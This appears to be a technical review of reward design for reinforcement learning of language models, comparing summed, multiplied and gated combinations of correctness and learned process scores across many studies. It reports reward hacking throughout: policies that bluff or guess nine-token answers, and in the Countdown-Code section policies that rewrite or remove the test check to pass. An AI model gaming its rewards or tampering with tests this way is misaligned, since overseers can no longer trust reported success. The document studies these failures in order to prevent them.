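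Since p can't exceed 1, any λ below 1 keeps a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, but training can still favor a way of answering that is wrong more often if it earns more on average. Suppose careful reasoning solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts and averages p = 0.3, while fluent bluffing never solves it and averages p = 0.9. With λ = 0.2, careful reasoning earns 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 on average and bluffing earns 0.18. Careful reasoning earns more only if λ times the difference in p is less than the difference in accuracy, which here means a λ below about 0.17. Harder problems require a smaller λ. If the rewards are multiplied instead, bluffing earns nothing on any of these problems because it never solves them.

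With the product, no wrong answer scores higher than a right one, but a less accurate policy can still earn more than a more accurate one. A policy's average reward is its accuracy multiplied by the average p of its correct answers, so a higher p can make up for lower accuracy. A plain policy that is right 60% of the time with p = 0.5 earns 0.30, while a stylish one that is right 40% of the time with p = 0.9 earns 0.36. Under the sum with λ = 0.2, the plain policy earns more, 0.70 compared with 0.58.

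A compromise is to pay every correct answer a fixed amount and let it earn a bonus for p:

gated bonus: c × (1 + λp)

With λ = 0.2, the plain policy earns 0.66 and the stylish one 0.47. Wrong answers still earn nothing.

### What normalisation does to the two rewards

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. How much the sum and the product then differ depends on how many answers in the group are correct:

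| Group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Ranks answers by p | Ranks answers by p |
| Mixed | Ranks answers by c and p together | Ranks correct answers by p, above all wrong ones |
| All wrong | Ranks answers by p | No signal |

When every answer is correct, the summed reward is 1 + λp and the multiplied reward is p. Normalisation removes the added 1 and the factor λ, so the advantages are identical. Multiplying therefore gives no extra protection against reward hacking through style on problems that the policy always solves.

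Suppose four correct answers have product rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Their mean is 0.815 and their standard deviation is about 0.011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same advantages, so a tiny style bonus can affect the update as much as a large one.

Small differences in p matter much less when the group contains a wrong answer. With rewards of 0, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 and the correct ones have advantages of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.61. The product therefore pushes hardest towards style late in training, when groups without a wrong answer become common.

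*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where it leads to reward hacking, and calls it "illusory advantage". The simplest fix is to skip the division. The four advantages in the example would then range from −0.015 to 0.015.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested leaving out this division on an 8-billion-parameter model with a learned reward. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. They explain that the division gives every prompt the same influence on training, even if the differences between its scores are mostly noise. Leaving it out made little difference for right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), many implementations of GRPO still divide by default.

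In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the product can discourage correct answers. Suppose two correct answers have p = 0.9, a third correct answer has p = 0.1, and a fourth answer is wrong. The rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the third answer gets an advantage of −0.88, not far above the wrong answer's −1.11. Under a sum with λ = 0.5, even if the wrong answer had p = 0.9, the third answer would get −0.12 and the wrong one −1.59.

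If every answer in a group is wrong, the product gives the policy no signal, the same loss that *PAPO* (2026) describes for outcome rewards. The sum still gives a signal, but only from p, and normalisation cancels the weight λ. For example, if one of eight wrong answers has p = 1 and the others have p = 0, its advantage is 2.65 whether λ is 1 or 0.001. Choosing a small λ to limit the learned score's influence therefore has no effect in this group.

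### Experiments with simple rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) calculated how small the weight would need to be in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In their model, a policy can either attempt the task, which sometimes succeeds, or do something easier that always earns the second reward but never solves the task. The table gives the largest safe weight on the second reward, relative to a weight of 1 on correctness. The last two columns are for GRPO with groups of eight.

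| Chance of success at the task | No division | Division, policy starts mostly on the task | Division, policy starts mostly on the easy option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division, the limit equals the chance of success, as in the bluffing example. The division makes the sum safer on easy problems but more dangerous on hard ones. In the last cell, the easy option won at every weight tested, down to 0.001. Since training data usually mixes easy and hard problems, there may be no single weight that is safe for all of them.

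They then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. A program can compute both exactly, so any failure comes from the formula or the training, and not from a flawed scorer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Reward | Solved in four attempts | Average tokens | Answers both correct and short |
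|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Product | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated bonus | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Under both sums, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. Leaving out the division didn't prevent this when the weights were equal, because a short wrong answer then earns as much as a long correct one and is much easier to produce.

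The multiplied reward failed in the same way, even though it gives nothing for a short wrong answer, probably because it also gives nothing for a long correct one. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's answers were both correct and short, so almost all of its successful reasoning received no reward. A bare guess is always short and occasionally right, so guessing is an easy way to start getting reward.

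The last column supports this explanation. The product rewards only answers that are both correct and short, yet the model trained on it produced fewer such answers than the model trained on the gated bonus, probably because it converged on guessing before it could learn to reason briefly.

Li, Woo and colleagues' gated bonus gave a reward of 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short one. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, it lowered performance by about 5 percentage points and made responses 44% shorter. Their general formula divides the gated bonus by 1 + λ to keep the maximum reward at 1. As λ grows, the reward for a long correct answer shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches the product of the two rewards.

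In another experiment, any negative final answer earned the second reward, as it might from a faulty marking program. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. When the rewards were added with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model solved 61.6% of the problems in four attempts, but the smaller one solved 4.0% and made nearly all its answers negative. When they were multiplied, the smaller model solved 38.7% and the larger one 5.1%. Under multiplication, a correct answer to any of the other 95% of problems earns nothing, so a model loses no reward by giving a negative answer instead. The gated bonus matched training on correctness alone for both models.

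These second rewards are cruder than a process score. A PRM rarely gives a sound solution exactly zero, so multiplying correctness by a PRM's score would usually still give that solution some reward. Multiplying is most dangerous when the scorer gives very low scores to the kind of correct solution that the policy already writes.

### Products with many factors

A product of many factors can also be low even when no single factor is. Five factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, so a solution that is fairly good in every respect scores the same as one with four perfect factors and one of 0.33. Averaging would give them 0.8 and 0.87. Scorer errors also accumulate. If each of five scorers wrongly gives a good solution zero 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good solutions earn nothing.

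*SCOPE-RL* (2026) limits how much any one factor can lower the score. For each of four undesirable kinds of step, its process score includes the factor 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, a solution made up entirely of one such kind loses half its score for that fault instead of all of it. Another factor favours short solutions, but it multiplies a score for useful reasoning, so the policy can't raise its reward by cutting steps that the answer needs, as it might if points for brevity were added separately.

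The severity of multiplying is useful when one failure makes everything else worthless. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) trained an assistant for financial advisers to call software tools. Its correctness score multiplied three factors: whether the tools it named exist, how many of the required tools it called, and how accurate its parameters were. Adding the factors instead raised the rate of tool errors from 15% to 22% and lowered task completion by 8 points, because the policy made up for wrong tools with accurate parameters. The comparison used the developer's own set of 500 queries. Most of these factors are mechanical checks, which should produce fewer false zeros than a learned judge of reasoning.

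The choice between adding and multiplying may matter less when a low value of one score doesn't make the other worthless. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiplied a reward model's score by a measure of how different a response is in meaning from the others in its group. Multiplying gave a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.2% for adding the two scores after putting them on a common scale. On a test of harder prompts, multiplying scored 31.1% and adding 32.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. They chose to multiply partly because it doesn't require a common scale or a weight to balance the scores.

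### VARL

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied correctness by a learned score that changes during training. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator alongside the policy. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a person, and not the policy, wrote an output, and the reward is:

reward = c × D

For each feature of an output, an ideal discriminator would compare how often it occurs in the two sources:

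D = frequency in human outputs / (frequency in human outputs + frequency in policy outputs)

Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's stories have an ominous tone. An ominous story then gets D = 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17, and any other story gets 0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64. When the frequencies match, both kinds of story get 0.5. The reward for a stylistic habit therefore falls as the policy overuses it, whereas a fixed reward model would keep rewarding it.

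Discriminators can make training unstable, so VARL limits how its discriminator is trained. It uses only outputs that pass the verifier, and mixes recent outputs with earlier ones so that the discriminator can still recognize patterns in the policy's older outputs. It also pauses updates to the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%, so that the policy can catch up.

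The average reward splits into two factors:

average reward = pass rate × average D of the outputs that pass

Damani and colleagues write the second factor as an average over all outputs, but this is correct only if D is uncorrelated with passing. Suppose half the outputs pass and have D = 0.2, while the other half fail and have D = 0.8. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but using the average D over all outputs would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The policy is therefore rewarded for making its correct outputs look human, but not its wrong ones.

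The factors also show how much lost accuracy a matching style can offset. In the story example, the average D is 0.40 when half the stories are ominous and 0.50 when the tone matches the human one. This increase would offset a fall in the pass rate from 60% to about 49%.

Damani and colleagues also considered rewarding correct outputs with the log-odds of D instead of D itself. This would undermine the gate, because the log-odds are negative whenever D is below 0.5. A correct output with D = 0.3 would earn −0.85, less than the zero for a wrong one, so the policy could raise its reward by producing a wrong output instead. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same problem, since its scores have no natural zero and may be negative. D is a probability between 0 and 1, so it avoids this problem and also limits how much any single output can earn.

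### Bug fixing and stories

The first test was fixing faulty Python programs, with 22,000 training examples, each with a person's correction. People usually change only a few lines. Training on the verifier alone, which ran each program's tests, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction not to in the prompt. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the verifier alone did, and kept its edits close in size to the human ones. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

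The discriminator received the corrected program but not the reasoning before it. VARL therefore scores the form of the result, and this experiment provides little evidence about process rewards. Programmers also have good reason to want the stylistic property of small edits, because small edits are easier to review.

The story-writing task comes closer to reward hacking through style. No program can verify a story, so a language model judged each one against a human story for the same prompt, and c was 1 if the judge preferred the policy's story. This made the first factor a learned reward too. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then judged the results with different instructions. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, and training on the first judge alone raised it slightly more.

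That small advantage came with a large change in style. GPT-5.5 also labelled the stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the stories from the policy trained on the judge alone had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the stories from the other methods. The policy trained with VARL wrote more varied stories, and their mix of features was much closer to that of human stories.

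Another language model wrote short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator received these instead of the story. Since the descriptions mention tone and how descriptive the prose is, they gave the discriminator direct information about two of the habits that the evaluation then measured.

Multiplying by correctness doesn't stop a learned factor from relying on a stylistic artifact. When the discriminator read the raw stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down during training, and the policy won fewer comparisons. In this case, the researchers seem to have needed to remove most of the information about length from what the discriminator could read.

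### A verifier that the policy can tamper with

The last test used Countdown-Code, which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed to measure reward hacking. The policy must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as 54 / 2 + 29 to reach 56 from 2, 29 and 54. It receives and returns two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test to accept anything. Running its solution against the original test gives the true reward.

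Khalifa and colleagues found that most of the eight models they tested didn't learn to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Several did start cheating when they were first trained on demonstrations, only about 1.2% of which contained cheating. One 7-billion-parameter model cheated in 96.3% of its responses, nearly always by removing the check from the test file.

Damani and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model and demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated. In this test, D is therefore the probability that o4-mini wrote the output. With the flawed verifier alone, the cheating rate was above 96% at all three KL penalty strengths (β of 0, 0.001 and 0.01). VARL brought it down to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward.

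The comparison with KL penalties is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because the penalties were small. Even if the reference model cheated in only 1% of its responses, a policy that always cheated would add about 4.6 to the divergence. With β = 0.01, this lowers the reward by 0.046 points, while passing the test adds 1 point. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the cheating, but it might also have kept the policy from learning the task. In the story experiment, stronger penalties limited the gains in win rate.

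An ideal discriminator wouldn't push cheating as low as 1%. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and only 1% of the policy's passing outputs do, it would give cheating outputs D = 0.91, because cheating is more typical of the demonstrations. The policy would then gain by cheating more. Either the real discriminator didn't associate cheating with o4-mini's demonstrations, or the policy's cheating looked different from o4-mini's. Cheating did increase briefly around step 30 before falling again, and Damani and colleagues suspect that the discriminator learned to detect it once it became common.

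### The direct comparison

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the equally weighted sum c + D. On bug fixing, the sum did about as well as the product. Small edits raise D whether or not the program works, and they don't prevent it from working, so the policy could improve both scores at once. On Countdown-Code, the sum allowed much more cheating than the product.

A rough calculation shows why. Early in training, suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and have D = 0.5, while cheating always passes and has D = 0.05 because the discriminator recognises it:

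| Reward | Honest attempt | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, c + D | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Product, c × D | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gated bonus, c × (1 + D) | 0.30 | 1.05 |

Adding the rewards gives an output a full point for passing, however suspicious it looks, while multiplying them removes most of that point if the output looks suspicious. These training runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the division can't explain why adding the rewards failed.

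On Countdown-Code, the learned score guards against a faulty verifier. The usual argument for multiplying is that a reliable verifier can cancel the reward for a pleasing style. Multiplying does both, because either factor can cancel the other, but only the protection against a faulty verifier explains the difference between adding and multiplying on this task. The policy cheated by tampering with a test, not through style, and the discriminator saw only the returned files. The experiment therefore doesn't show that multiplying would stop a policy from adding stylistic flourishes to its reasoning.

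The gated bonus was the only combination that worked with the reward for short answers, but it would probably have failed on this task, as the last row of the table shows. It relies entirely on the verifier, which is a mistake when the policy can rewrite the test. When the verifier is sound but the process score is unreliable, as is more common in mathematics, giving every correct answer a fixed reward seems safer than using a pure product.

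## Trials of multiplied and gated process rewards

In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments, a gated bonus worked well with a second reward that a program could measure exactly. Process scores for reasoning usually come from learned models, which make mistakes. Researchers have tried gates and products with such scores in programming, mathematics and questions about images, and most report higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone. But accuracy can rise even if the scorer still rewards style, and few of the trials checked whether it did.

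### A bonus for programs that pass their tests

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, train models to reason about a programming problem and then write the code. Their method, which first appeared under the name Posterior-GRPO, uses this reward:

reward = format + outcome + process score (only if the program passes every test)

The format and outcome scores are each 0 or 1, and the process score lies between 0 and 1. Because the process score counts only when a program passes its tests, a failing program earns at most 1 point, however good its reasoning looks. A properly formatted program that passes earns between 2 and 3.

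To train the scorer, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems. It then wrote an improved version and a damaged one, with flaws such as a factual error or a missing step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the better version in each pair. On 219 pairs that people had checked, it picked the sounder reasoning only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

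Even so, the reward helped. A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% on a set of programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on outcome and format, and 58.5% with the gated process score. In mathematics, the gated score raised average accuracy from 48.0% to 51.5%, but more than half of that gain came from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems.

Fan and colleagues also tested adding the process score without the gate. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while performance on new problems stagnated. With the gate, the process score rose slowly and performance improved with it. Multiplying the process score by the share of tests passed worked better than plain addition but worse than the hard gate. These experiments test for reward hacking, but they don't show whether style was responsible.

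In a preliminary study, GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning behind about 33,000 programs. Programs with flawless reasoning passed their tests 27% of the time, and those with flawed reasoning 23%, a statistically significant but weak link. Of the programs that passed, 62% had flawed reasoning. All of those would get through the gate, so only the process score could distinguish them from programs with sound reasoning.

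On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the model trained with the gated score used 23.4% fewer tokens than the outcome-trained model, so padding doesn't explain its gains. The researchers also checked whether the scorer had learned the stylistic habits of the Qwen model that wrote its training pairs. When they replaced half of those pairs with ones from a Llama model, the scorer's accuracy on the 219 test pairs fell from 62.6% to 55.3%. They suggest that mixing the sources diluted the signal about quality. But the same Qwen model wrote the test pairs, so a scorer that relied on Qwen's habits would also do worse. Accuracy fell on an outside benchmark too, which makes Qwen's habits unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rewording the trained model's reasoning and scoring it again would have been a more direct test.

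### Comparing only the correct answers

In ReCode, GRPO normalises the total reward. *PAPO* normalises the outcome and process scores separately and then adds them:

advantage = outcome advantage + process advantage

The outcome advantage is the standard GRPO advantage. The process advantage normalizes each correct response's process score using the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses only. It is zero for wrong responses, or when a group has fewer than two correct ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reads each solution alongside a reference solution and gives it a process score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

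Suppose four of eight responses are wrong, two are correct with a process score of 1, and two are correct with a score of 0.5. The advantages are:

| Response | Product of outcome and process | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, process score 1 | 1.51 | 2.00 |
| Correct, process score 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1.00 |

PAPO separates the two kinds of correct response more strongly. On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% with PAPO, 46.7% with the product and 46.3% with the outcome reward alone. The paper attributes the product's weak result partly to groups in which every answer is correct. In those groups, however, the product and PAPO give the same advantages, because the outcome advantage is zero and both methods normalise the same process scores. Unless the difference between their results is due to chance, it must come from groups with both right and wrong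 answers.

Separate normalisation can also penalise correct answers heavily. If six of eight responses are correct and only one loses half a mark for its reasoning, that response gets an advantage of −1.66, close to the −1.73 for a wrong answer. In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, the one marked down would get −1.65, worse than the −1.00 for a wrong answer. Larger groups would therefore lose a basic benefit of gating, that a correct answer never does worse than a wrong one.

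*PAPO* comes closer than the other trials to testing style, because it includes runs that replace the judge's score with length or random numbers:

| Process signal | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score, correct responses only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score of 0, 0.5 or 1, correct responses only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Length, correct responses only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
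| Length, all responses | 43.1% | 1.7% |

The last two rows show what a gate does when the process score is length, a purely stylistic signal. Rewarding length in every response almost destroyed the model's accuracy. Rewarding it only in correct responses prevented the collapse, but accuracy still ended lower than with outcome-only training. The judge's score worked much better than length, so its benefit can't come from length alone.

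Three people also marked 500 of the solutions that the judge had scored. They agreed with the judge on 94.6% of the 332 solutions with correct answers. The judge's scores were higher than theirs by an average of 0.02 on the longest quarter of the solutions and 0.01 on the others. The difference was similarly small for solutions with an explicit verification phrase.

These results are reassuring about ordinary solutions, but the base model wrote those solutions before training. As in Tiwari and colleagues' tests, a scorer can score ordinary text fairly and still reward habits that emerge during training. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of responses had explicit verification steps after training with PAPO, compared with 22.7% after outcome-only training. Some of these checks are useful, such as substituting x = 9 back into the original equation. Others could be like the spurious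 "25 − 25 = 0" in the price example. Removing the checks and scoring the solutions again would show how much reward the checks earned.

### Products of several judgements

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, train a model to answer questions about images. Before answering, it decides whether the question needs written reasoning. Its reward is:

reward = 0.9 × (judging × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

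The judging score is 1 if the model correctly decides whether to reason, and 0 otherwise. The thinking score averages three yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini on whether the logic holds, whether the claims match the image and known facts, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The answer score is 1 or 0. Multiplying these scores is meant to block lucky guesses, so a correct answer to a hard question without reasoning earns only the 0.1 for format.

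Shu and colleagues compared the product with a plain average of the three scores and with a reward for the answer alone. On two benchmarks of visual reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model scored:

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Product of the three scores | 49.4% | 63.8% |

The average did slightly worse than rewarding the answer alone. Like Salimi and colleagues' average, it can score a wrong answer above a correct one.

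Replacing the yes-or-no verdicts with continuous scores between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Shu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a judge can't consistently distinguish a 0.7 from a 0.8. Yes-or-no verdicts may also limit reward hacking through style. A smoother phrase might raise a continuous score by 0.01, a difference that normalisation can enlarge, but such a phrase will rarely turn a "no" into a "yes".

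The trial measured accuracy and the judge's scores, neither of which isolates style. Scores for logic, factual support and consistency rose throughout training, but training rewarded those same scores, so more persuasive writing could explain part of the rise. Shu and colleagues say their reward eliminates shortcuts. That claim rests on the reward's design, which works only for faults that Gemini detects. A correct answer with polished but invalid reasoning still receives the full reward if Gemini accepts the reasoning.

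*SCOPE-RL* also multiplies several judgements, but softens most of them. A language model splits each correct solution into steps and labels every step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward for a correct answer is:

reward = share of useful steps × four penalty factors × length factor

Wrong answers get a reward of zero. A correct answer can also get zero if the judge finds no useful steps. The penalty factors are the 1 − λr terms from the previous section, which never reach zero. The length factor is 1 / (1 + α ln(N + 1)), where N is the number of steps, so it falls slowly as solutions get longer.

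The formula leaves some room for step inflation. Suppose a ten-step solution has six useful steps, two redundant ones, one mechanical one and one error. If every penalty has a strength of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the solution's reward is 0.39. Splitting each useful step in two raises the reward to 0.51, because the share of useful steps grows faster than the length factor falls. But the judge sets the step boundaries, so the policy would have to influence them through its writing.

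Training has two stages, and only the second uses this reward. Qwen3-8B's results on four mathematics and science benchmarks were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 55.8% | 6,936 |
| First stage only | 65.9% | 6,948 |
| Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 |
| Both, without the useful-step share | 58.8% | 4,281 |
| Both, without the penalty factors | 60.9% | 5,328 |
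| Both, without the length factor | 63.3% | 7,882 |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. The gated process score added only 0.5 points, though it made solutions 16% shorter. With a different training dataset, it added 2.4 points. The models in the last three rows started the second stage from the same checkpoint and never received reward for a wrong answer, yet each ended less accurate than it started. A poorly designed process score can therefore lower accuracy even with a correctness gate.

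In *SCOPE-RL*, three experts also compared 200 pairs of correct solutions. They preferred the fully trained model's solution to the outcome-trained model's in 70.5% of pairs. They favored it most often for conciseness (72%) and least often for logical coherence (59.5%). This is some independent evidence about presentation. But the experts didn't compare these solutions with those from the first stage, so their preferences don't isolate the effect of the gated reward or show how much of the judge's score came from style.

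### Process scores for wrong answers

Strict gates ignore everything useful in a wrong solution. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the process score for wrong answers but remove its average:

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × adjusted process score

PROGRS leaves the process reward model's score unchanged for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, it subtracts the average score of all wrong answers in the group. This should stop fluent wrong answers from getting a large bonus while still favouring the better wrong answers.

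In one example, a model was asked to find the largest value of an expression with four variables. It assumed all four were equal and answered 0.75, when the correct answer is about 0.81. The argument was orderly, and the PRM gave it 0.736. Wrong answers in the group averaged 0.643, so this answer's score after the adjustment was only 0.093.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS averaged 35.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for outcome-only training with the same number of responses per prompt. Removing the adjustment for wrong answers lowered the average to 32.2%. The largest drop was on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, just below the 68.4% for outcome-only training.

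The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were less favourable. PROGRS did better than outcome-only training on three of the six benchmarks, but its best run averaged 42.1% across all six, compared with 42.6% for one outcome-only run.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average only from wrong responses, which changes the expected update. They argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing that update, which would be true if they subtracted a constant from every response. Lowering the reward for every wrong answer by 0.643 makes wrong answers less attractive relative to correct ones, much as a larger reward for correctness would. This probably explains part of the benefit, and a run with a larger outcome reward would show how much.

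PROGRS doesn't divide the process score by its standard deviation, so a stylistic bonus of 0.01 stays small even when nothing else separates the responses. However, it lowers the process score when the PRM's confidence changes sharply between neighbouring steps. This favours solutions whose steps all look equally convincing, so it may encourage a certain style. The trial measured accuracy and response length but did not include a rewording test. Length changed little on MATH-500, from 674 tokens with outcome-only training to 684 with PROGRS, so longer answers don't explain the accuracy gain there.

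*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the usual gate by using the PRM only when every response in a group is wrong, since the verifier then provides no signal. If some responses are correct and others wrong, training uses only the verifier. If all are correct, the group provides no signal.

In an all-wrong group, each step's value is the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps. VeriGate normalises these values across the group to get the advantages. The researchers also tried using the product of a solution's step scores as the reward for the whole solution, and tested both versions without the gate. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

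| Process reward | PRM on every prompt | PRM only in all-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum from each step to the end | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%, and a corrected version of GRPO without a PRM averaged 26.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but they averaged relative gains, and the figure comes largely from one benchmark that rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The absolute gain is 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

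VeriGate's advantages provably stay the same if every summed value for a prompt rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor, so a stylistic habit that changed all the values this way would earn nothing. But GRPO's normalisation already has this effect when each response gets a single reward. The proof also doesn't cover habits that only some of the responses have, and a policy can learn a habit only when responses differ in this way.

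The proof also does not rule out step inflation. Suppose one wrong solution has two steps and another has four, and the PRM gives each step 0.9. The first step of the longer solution has a value of 3.6 and an advantage of 1.72, while the first step of the shorter one has a value of 1.8 and an advantage of −0.16. Training therefore favours the longer solution, even though its steps are no better.

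The experiments give some evidence that VeriGate limits reward hacking. On hard problems, Agrawal and colleagues scored the trained policies with the PRM used in training and with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd. The policy trained on the product of step scores without a gate scored 0.51 with the training PRM and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score reflects better reasoning only if Math-Shepherd can be trusted, and the two PRMs may share some stylistic preferences.

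The style analysis covered only the policy trained without a gate. Its wrong solutions with high PRM scores were longer than those with low scores and repeated certain stylistic and structural words. The same analysis of VeriGate's solutions would have shown whether the gate reduced these patterns.

### Building the product into the score

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, need no verifier while training the policy. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, trains a reward model to estimate h, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then a product:

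P(correct) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

Each step's reward is log(1 − h), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of this probability. Suppose h is 0.8 for the false third step in the fluent wrong solution to the price problem, and 0.05 for each of the other steps. The false step then gets −1.61, the others get −0.05 each, and the estimated probability that the solution is correct is 17%.

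The reward model learns from solutions labelled by whether the final answer is correct and, if it is wrong, which step contains the first error. Training raises the product for correct solutions, while for wrong ones it lowers the product and raises h at the first error. This connects every step score to the outcome. It also gives the score the same meaning for every prompt and a natural zero, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks.

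No step can score above zero, so padding can't raise the total. But a response that attempts very little has few opportunities to go wrong. The reward model must learn to give such responses low scores, or the policy could exploit the same loophole it can when the reward is the minimum of the step scores.

Zhang and colleagues derive the step rewards from potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the potential is the same at the end of every response. Here the final potential is the learned score, so a policy can raise its total reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

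The score works well for choosing between solutions. When it picked the best of 128 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM and 55.8% for the best alternative. When it guided a search that started from 100 candidates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative.

Zhang and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with this score matched training with a verifier, while some other reward models gave rising rewards as accuracy fell. This is evidence that the score avoids a collapse in accuracy, but it provides little evidence about style, because a model can pick up a stylistic habit without becoming less accurate.

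### When the model rarely succeeds

*What Broke and Why* (November 2026) raises a practical objection to hard gates. If the model rarely succeeds, almost no response receives the process score, and the reward becomes as sparse as an outcome reward. The paper therefore splits the reward into terms that always count and terms that count only after success.

The problem is worse for methods that compare correct responses with each other. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct response but only a 1% chance of containing at least two, so PAPO would almost never use its process score on such a problem.

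A small model can get no reward on many of its training problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that this happened to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 45.6% of problems from MATH and 82.9% of problems from a harder dataset. After one pass of outcome-only training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

The first stage of *SCOPE-RL*, before any gated process score applies, provides a reward signal even on problems the model never solves. When the model solves a problem in fewer than half of its attempts, training gives it a series of easier sub-questions followed by the main problem. A program checks each answer, and no language model judges the reasoning. A sub-question earns credit only if all earlier ones are also correct. With four sub-questions, a response that answers only the first two correctly earns 0.25. Average accuracy was 66.4% when the two stages were trained in order and 61.0% when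 they were mixed from the start.

Fan and colleagues tried something similar, combining the gated process score with a reward that always applies. This reward gives −1 to code that doesn't compile, −0.6 to code that crashes, −0.3 to code that fails a test and 1 to code that passes. On LiveCodeBench, this reward alone gave 24.1% accuracy, ReCode gave 25.3%, and the combination gave 27.1%. The differences are only a few problems, but the arrangement makes sense because describing broken code more confidently can't make it compile, so this term can always apply without rewarding style.

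Format also always counts toward the reward in SAIL-RL, but it teaches the model nothing about solving a problem. Shu and colleagues therefore trained their model on 400,000 worked examples, then removed trivial and unsolvable problems before reinforcement learning.

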